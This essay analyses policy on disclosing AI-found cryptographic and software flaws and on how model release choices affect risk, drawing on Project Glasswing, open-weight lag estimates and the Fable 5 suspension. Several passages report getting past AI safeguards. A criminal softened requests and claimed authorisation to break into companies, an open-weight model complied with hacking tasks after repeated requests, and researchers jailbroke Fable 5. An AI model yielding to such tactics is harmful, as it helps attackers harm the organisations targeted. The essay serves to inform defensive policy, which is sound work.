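On 2 December, US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The announcement came from CISA, the White House cyber office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The officials said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected systems, as Paoletto (2026) notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Eight technology companies backed the call to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible.

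In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly informed the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and have always existed, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

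Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that an independent official, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and saw no immediate threat. Whitehouse is chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed.

| Finding | Was the affected system in use? | What the public learned | What followed |
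|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack, July | No | The full attack | The designers withdrew HAWK the next day |
| Lattice results, November | Related standards were, but the attack did not threaten them | The full results, with an expert assessment | The standards stayed in place |
| Private findings, December | Yes | That weaknesses exist and what to switch to | Calls to switch sooner, and guesses about what the weaknesses are |

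Publishing the private findings in full could do enormous harm, because replacing cryptography takes years. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a presidential order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Saying nothing would also be dangerous. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so others with similar models may soon do the same. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and upgrading the encryption later can't protect messages that have already been copied. Defenders also couldn't count on detecting the attackers, because decoding a copied message leaves no trace on the victim's computers.

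A warning without the method was therefore a reasonable compromise. It could work because the remedy already existed and was the same no matter which older system was weak. A bank can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with its old encryption. A warning this vague would achieve little in the hospital case, because the software's makers cannot fix a flaw unless they know what it is.

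But the official advice also gave outsiders clues. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods that it had not approved for them, without saying that anyone had broken those methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, studied which methods the guidance singled out. He inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type, and that it might run on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, then wrote that a reliable source had named one such curve as "broken", while noting that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. Neither report is confirmed, but within days they had given anyone hoping to repeat the discovery a likely place to start.

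Such a clue does more harm when the remedy is slow. Suppose attackers would find a weakness at a rate of 0.05 per year without help. Over a three-year migration, they would have about a 14 percent chance of finding it. If a clue made their search ten times faster, that chance would rise to 78 percent. With a 60-day repair, the same clue would raise the chance only from about 1 percent to 8 percent. These rates are invented, and the clue could also make defenders act much faster. Still, officials whose remedy will take years have good reason to recommend replacing a broad class of systems at once, so that the list of systems to replace does not reveal the weak one.

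Vague warnings also cause problems. NIST, the public standards agency, referred only to "quantum-vulnerable" encryption, which gives attackers less to go on but leaves organisations unsure what to replace first. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare wrote that the company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal" and that it could not yet give all the details. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly.

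Soghoian fears alarmed organisations will rush the change and knock important systems offline, and also understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, which leaves the public debate to people who are guessing. An independent panel like the one that assessed the lattice results could have examined the private findings under the same promise and published only its judgement of how urgent they were.

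### Whether to slow the search itself

The discoveries also raised the question of whether companies should keep looking for more. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work, and limits on customers' ability to find weaknesses with commercial AI. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the agency might get a "first look" at findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work, citing Reuters. The joint statement mentions no pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one.

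*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Goldwasser welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, national security agencies and cryptographers. She calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, especially if defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, because people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive attempts to break them, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

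The race between two searches supports her on this point. Pausing the companies' own research would slow defenders' search for weaknesses without slowing a foreign laboratory that has its own model. Attackers would then be more likely to find a weakness first, and would keep it secret for longer if they did.

There are two arguments for pausing the research. First, every discovery is another secret that a company has to guard, and a thief or a careless employee could pass it to attackers who would never have made it themselves. Second, finding a weakness helps only if somebody can repair it. If replacing the vulnerable system takes five years, finding the weakness a month earlier gains defenders very little, while a theft in the meantime could be disastrous. These are reasons for tight security and for starting the replacement early. They would justify a pause only if theft were more likely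 than independent discovery, which seems doubtful when two companies have just made similar discoveries separately.

Limits on customers are easier to defend, because some customers are criminals. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. But academic cryptographers are customers too, and would need an exemption to keep testing the systems everyone depends on.

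The "first look" would let the NSA learn of weaknesses before most defenders, and it could use them to read foreign messages. Because the agency counts some secret use as a benefit, it may prefer to wait when the public would be better off with a warning. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, and only people with access to classified information can answer. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by reporting to a civilian agency at the same time.

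### Two cases from biology and chemistry

Researchers in other fields have faced the same choice without a body like CERT/CC to turn to. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that a small drug company ran while preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on weapons threats. Its researchers took software that normally proposed new medicines and avoided toxic ones, and made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidate molecules that met their threshold, none of which they made. Some were known nerve agents, and the software predicted that some new ones would be more toxic still.

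Well-meaning people found this latent capability first. The company had sold and used such software for years, and its staff wrote that they had never seriously considered misuse. They published the episode as a warning but held back the molecules. Nobody could have issued a patch, because the software was doing what it was designed to do with one preference reversed, and similar tools and data were already public. The article may have given some attackers the idea, but making a nerve agent takes far more than a list of molecules, and chemists and governments could hardly discuss controls on a danger they had not heard of. Since no private group of defenders could have fixed the problem, disclosing the capability and withholding the molecules was probably the best choice available.

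In a later case, researchers had a group to tell, the makers of the software that DNA manufacturers use to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that the software often missed them, even though the rewritten proteins might still work. The Microsoft-led research began in 2023. Before it appeared in *Science* in October 2025, the researchers worked quietly with the software makers, who improved their products and distributed the updates. The updated software caught, on average, about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to keep their function.

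The researchers borrowed this procedure from computer security. It worked because a handful of software makers could protect many DNA companies, and it often works in computer security for the same reason. Other scientists need the researchers' data to check the results, but attackers could misuse it. The researchers therefore gave it to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which reviews each request and requires a stronger case for more sensitive material.

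The repair still let through a few percent of the most worrying sequences, and better screening does nothing about companies that do not screen their orders. The results were all computer predictions. The researchers did not make the toxins, so nobody knows exactly how many of the missed sequences would have been harmful. But publishing after the repair probably did little to help attackers, and it alerted other companies to update their software.

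### What a leak does to the schedule

All these plans depend on the secret lasting until defenders are ready, but word of the two PHP flaws of October 2026 leaked before they were fixed. Researchers had found the flaws with OpenAI and Google models and reported them privately. PHP runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, and its maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Attempted attacks had begun about 12 hours before the fixes, and the full details came out about three and a half days after them.

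The days between releasing a repair and publishing details of the flaw normally give defenders time to install it. Suppose a project plans to release a repair on day 20 and publish the details on day 24. If attackers need the details to build an exploit, everyone who installs the repair within those four days is safe. But if a rumour gets out on day 15 and AI agents use it to find the flaw within a day, even the quickest users are exposed from day 16 to day 20, because no repair is available yet.

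Once word of a flaw is out, the project can release an unfinished repair or tell users to protect themselves with cruder measures. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that, as of 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass break-ins. The fast repair and the crude measures may have prevented mass break-ins, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people feared. Either way, a project that expects leaks can decide in advance what users should switch off.

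The risk of a leak also limits how many people a finder should tell. Return to the numbers at the start, where private notice leads to 5 units of harm and publication to 20, and suppose that a leak before the repair leads to 30. If the chance of a leak is *ℓ*, private notice leads on average to

5 × (1 − *ℓ*) + 30 × *ℓ*

units of harm. This is less than the harm from publication as long as *ℓ* is below 60 percent. If each person who knows has an independent 2 percent chance of letting the secret slip, ten people have an 18 percent chance of a leak between them, and the expected harm is about 10 units. With 46 people, the chance passes 60 percent, and the researcher might as well have published.

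Telling more people about the flaws can be worth the risk of a leak if each of them can fix something. Software makers can't fix flaws they don't know about, so leaving one out is also risky. Most hospitals can only install the update once it exists, so telling them earlier would add thousands of people who might leak the flaws but couldn't help fix them.

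## How the manner of release changes the risk

Any user of a new model might find an ability that the developer's tests missed, and that user could be a defender who reports it or an attacker who doesn't. The way the developer releases the model affects how many defenders and attackers can look for such abilities, whether anyone can monitor them, and what the developer can still do after someone finds one.

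### Four ways to release a model

| Manner of release | Who can search for hidden abilities | Who can watch the search | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff and invited testers | The developer | Yes, unless someone steals the parameters |
| Vetted defenders | Staff and the chosen organisations | The developer, and each organisation's own managers | It can end access, but not recall what users have learned |
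| Hosted public access | Anyone with an account, within the safeguards | The provider | It can end access, but not recall exploits that users have already made |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers, including by fine-tuning | Nobody | No |

A model can do harm even if its developer keeps it in-house. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face. A developer's small staff also knows little about most of the world's software. Vetted organisations given access to the model know their own products well, and the developer can require them to report what they find, but the model or its findings could leak from each additional organisation.

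The provider of a hosted model can monitor how it is used but may not notice misuse. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), an article on the website Lawfare, describes a criminal who was not very careful and used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the attacker softened the wording of the request and repeated that the work was authorised. The case became public because investigators obtained the attacker's files from a server.

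A developer can start with a few users and admit more later, or go back from hosted access to internal use. Once it has published the parameters, it can't return to a more restricted form of release.

### Why waiting has value

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its model has a dangerous hidden ability. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *B* the benefit of publishing the parameters, and *H* the harm that attackers would do with the ability. Publishing now is worth *B* − *pH* on average. The developer could instead spend a few months testing, which costs *c* in delayed benefits and reveals the ability, if there is one, with probability *q*. If the tests reveal it, the developer keeps the parameters private, so the world loses the benefit and avoids the harm. Waiting is better when

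*p* × *q* × (*H* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a dangerous ability, tests would find it half the time, release would bring a benefit of 100, the ability would cause a harm of 500, and delay would lose 10. The left side is 20, so the developer should wait. Waiting is worth 60 on average, compared with 50 for publishing at once. Economists call this extra value of keeping a choice open "option value".

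The result is different for a hosted model because the provider can block the dangerous use once it is discovered and keep offering everything else. If attackers would do 100 units of harm before the block, waiting would save *p* × *q* × 100, or 5 units. That is less than the loss from the delay, so the provider should release the model. Uncertainty about hidden abilities is therefore a much better reason to withhold parameters than to withhold hosted access.

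Waiting achieves nothing if nobody searches in the meantime, since *q* is then zero. It also achieves little if a rival is about to publish a model with the same ability, because the harm would happen anyway. OpenAI relied partly on this second point when it released gpt-oss.

A developer can also host a model for a while before publishing its parameters, so that outsiders can look for hidden abilities while someone can still intervene. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish the parameters at the end of the month. In between, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). But two weeks gives defenders little time. If they would need a year on average to find a hidden ability, they have about a 4 percent chance of finding it in two weeks and about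 39 percent in six months.

### The case for open weights

With open weights, far more defenders can search. The maker of the hospital software in the invented example does not have to apply to anyone or belong to an industry that an AI company considers important. It can fine-tune the model on its own code without the code or the flaws leaving its computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is mainly about the dangers of such models, but it acknowledges these benefits and adds that no provider can change or discontinue a model once people have downloaded it. Price also matters to a small software maker. One long run on an AISI network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far.

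Being able to use a model without anyone's permission matters most in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, it first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its requests to analyse the attack. According to a paper from Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, Hugging Face had to switch to running GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out, and at that moment they hindered only the victim.

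The manner of release also determines who can search for hidden capabilities. If only a company's staff and its chosen partners can search, everyone else depends on them to imagine what might be dangerous and to report honestly what they find. Anyone can test an open-weight model, including fraud investigators and hospital engineers whom AI companies would not have thought to hire.

The race between two searches strengthens this argument. In the original numbers, attackers found abilities at a rate of 0.5 per year and defenders at 1 per year. Suppose that publishing the parameters doubles the defenders' rate. The attackers' expected exclusive time then falls as long as their own rate rises less than eightfold, because defenders catch up twice as fast whenever attackers come first.

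### What openness costs after a discovery

That calculation covers only the time before defenders learn of the ability. After that, a hosted model is much easier to deal with. If attackers come first, defenders need 12 months on average to catch up on a hosted model, and the provider might need another two weeks to block the dangerous use. On an open-weight model, defenders would catch up in six months, but nobody could block the dangerous use, so they would have to protect the possible victims one by one. In this example, openness gives attackers less time only if defenders can do that within about six and a half months. Makers of well-maintained software might manage it, but vaccine developers would not.

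Nobody has shown that openness doubles the defenders' rate, and it clearly removes some of their other advantages. Providers have no logs of private use, so attackers can search without revealing what they have found. Attackers can also train away the model's refusals, though AISI did not need to in its tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

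The risk of releasing a model openly depends mainly on how fast defenders can act without the developer's help. Open release is a reasonable bet for a model whose worst plausible ability is finding flaws that somebody can repair within weeks, but a poor one for a model that might help people make a pathogen. For software, this depends on whether maintainers actually repair the flaws defenders find, and Project Glasswing provides the best evidence on that.

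### Who got Mythos Preview and what they found

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving Claude Mythos Preview to defenders before anyone else. Carlini and colleagues explained the reasoning on 7 April 2026, the day the programme began. They expected powerful models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automatic testing tools had done. But they thought attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies released such models carelessly.

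*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (Daily Security Review, 2026) reports that the project's partners include Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the equipment makers Cisco and Broadcom, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic later extended access to 150 more organisations, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

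By late May the partners had found hundreds of serious flaws in their own products, Aspen Digital reports. Anthropic wrote that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Outsiders can't check most of this, because companies often repair their own software quietly.

Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and the record of this work is public. Anthropic keeps a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but lets anyone check later whether Anthropic changed the details. The November figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures come from a copy of the dashboard's text posted on Openwall (2026),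 a security mailing list, except for the number of candidates, which comes from Aspen Digital.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

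### How much was fixed

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reached a much lower number. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in the same November ledger. Poireault reports that Garrity counted another 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

Both numbers are correct. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a comparison by a German trade site that runs its own search for flaws, maintainers have released patches for 629 flaws, and the ledger lists 217 as "fixed". The ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends, so the other 412 patched flaws are probably still among the 4,866. The two counts also give different trends. VulnCheck says that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between September and November. But *The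 Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) quotes a September dashboard figure of 421 patched flaws, so by that count maintainers had patched 208 more.

VulnCheck also takes about 1,650 findings marked as duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings. Better evidence for Garrity's point is that in September the ledger showed 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

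Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down as early as May because they did not have enough people to design fixes.

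Some of the reported flaws in the backlog aren't real, which makes it less dangerous but more tiresome to work through. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94 percent. But Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still undecided. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

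VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the count would also be low if fixes had arrived before attackers could use the flaws, or if attackers had used some of them without anyone noticing.

Anthropic holds a list of tens of thousands of possible flaws that are unfixed and mostly unchecked. A thief who copied the list would not have to search for the flaws.

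### How far behind open-weight models are

A programme like Glasswing gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get a similar model. AISI estimates how long that takes by finding the hosted model that scores about the same as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a hosted model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on simulated networks. It therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag was probably a little shorter.

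Two newer estimates are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an Epoch AI index of hacking ability and finds that the newer GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best hosted models from six or seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, finds that the gap has stayed broadly the same.

In July, AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight developers would be able to copy the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By December, its tests indicated that they could. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot AI published in November, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

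Anyone can therefore now download a model with roughly the capabilities Anthropic was restricting five months earlier. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the first Glasswing partners had a head start of about seven months over attackers who rely on open weights. Their head start over attackers who could jailbreak a hosted model was shorter, because GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June.

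### Whether the head start was long enough

Seven months is about 210 days, so by the formula for exposure, a company that needs 90 days to repair its products and get the updates to customers would be fully protected. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks seem to have been in roughly this position. A volunteer project that needs three years to work through its reports would still be exposed for almost two and a half years. A patch also protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic does not count how many do.

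Uren argued in June that trying to keep dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 on their own computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has largely confirmed this forecast, although few people own a computer that could run it. But restrictions that are certain to fail eventually can still delay attackers for months, which is valuable if defenders use the time. Uren's better point is that restrictions can't replace the work of defending, which has to happen anyway.

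Aspen Digital makes a related complaint that the US government put restrictions on models ahead of help for the people who run hospitals, power grids and water systems. It wants the cybersecurity agency CISA to give these operators a catalogue of AI tools, with worked examples and training in judging the output. The Glasswing figures support the emphasis on repair, and also suggest that handing out more tools for finding flaws would lengthen the backlog unless someone pays for people to check the results and fix the flaws. Aspen Digital also warns that tools deliver "noise without signal" when there are no such people to use them.

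In a second Aspen Digital paper, four Comcast employees object to how AI companies choose who gets access first. No AI company knows all the software that telephone networks or factories depend on, so it will overlook some. Organisations that it leaves out can't tell whether it judged them unimportant or simply had no dealings with them, and their competitors may gain an advantage. The paper proposes public rules on who qualifies, what they must do in return and in what order they get access. Comcast runs communications networks and would presumably like to qualify. Still, the objection applies to the hospital case, because the makers of record-keeping software for small hospitals were never likely to be on a list headed by Amazon and Apple.

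A longer head start would have helped these neglected defenders only if they had been using it. Most open-source projects were short of people, and another seven months at three patches a day would have fixed about 700 more flaws.

### Fable 5 is released, withdrawn and restored

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would still be far from anything harmful.

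Three days later, Anthropic received an order from the US government barring all foreign nationals from both models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had heard of a jailbreak.

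Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

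Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 was back online the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

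### Whether the bypass exposed anything new

A jailbreak adds no ability, so the danger of this one depended on what Fable 5 could do once it stopped refusing. The relevant measure is the difference between the best result an attacker could get with the bypass and the best result the same attacker could already get another way. If Haiku 4.5 can do the task, the difference for that task is zero, and switching off Fable 5 protected nobody from it.

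This is good evidence about the output in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the bypass, because the researchers showed only that the technique could get past the safeguards on an easy task. Like any test result, that was a lower bound. Comparisons with weaker models could not show whether the bypass would also work on a task that only a model like Mythos 5 can do, so somebody had to try it on harder tasks. Anthropic says the technique was narrow and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5. It also says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

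The comparison has another weakness, which also came up in the argument over AISLE's tests. Anthropic does not say in its account what hints the weaker models received or how many attempts they had. According to Anthropic, the original prompt also essentially directed Fable 5 to fix the flaws in a particular body of code, so the comparison may well have been fair. But the only detailed public account comes from Anthropic, whose own product was switched off.

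On the available evidence, the bypass probably exposed nothing new. The government might still have been right to worry for a few days, since on 12 June nobody outside Anthropic could easily have known that. But the government could have asked for a comparison with older models before issuing the order. Running a few of them on the same code takes hours, whereas the suspension lasted more than two weeks and also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders using it.

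Anthropic has since proposed that companies score jailbreaks on four points: how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they take, and how easily others could learn them. Fable 5's critics should have applied the first test, which would work equally well for a newly discovered ability that involves no jailbreak.

### What a provider can do after release

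The Fable 5 episode shows that a provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours. It also shows that a provider will rarely want to, because withdrawal takes the model away from everyone, including people using it to fix flaws, and leaves attackers with any exploits they have already made. A government can also order a withdrawal. This is one more argument for open weights, since the order of 12 June would not have affected a defender who relied on a downloaded model.

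Restricting a model is less disruptive. The provider can block one kind of request, limit how long the model may work on a single program, ban accounts, or reserve an ability for vetted users. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user loses only the extra ability. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse it discovers late, though it says this policy hurts its standing with customers. The exclusive window in the hospital example lasts 120 days, so by the time the company learned of the group's method, it would no longer have the records of how the group developed it.

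A provider can also retrain the model or its classifiers. Training a new classifier took Anthropic less than three weeks. Removing an ability from the model itself would be harder and often undesirable, because Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws came from the same improvements that made it good at repairing them. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a retrained version, but attackers will keep the old one.

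In November 2026, Anthropic decided to rely less on corrections after release. Its chief executive announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic separately moved the training of its next model from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the training delay on the day Amodei announced the pause.

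The pause leaves Anthropic with more choices, but it also means fewer people can search the new models for hidden abilities. The company has to make up for the missing outsiders with its own staff, government testers and partners. It also has limited time, because if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, attackers could have an unfiltered model comparable to the best hosted models of November 2026 between about March and June 2027.
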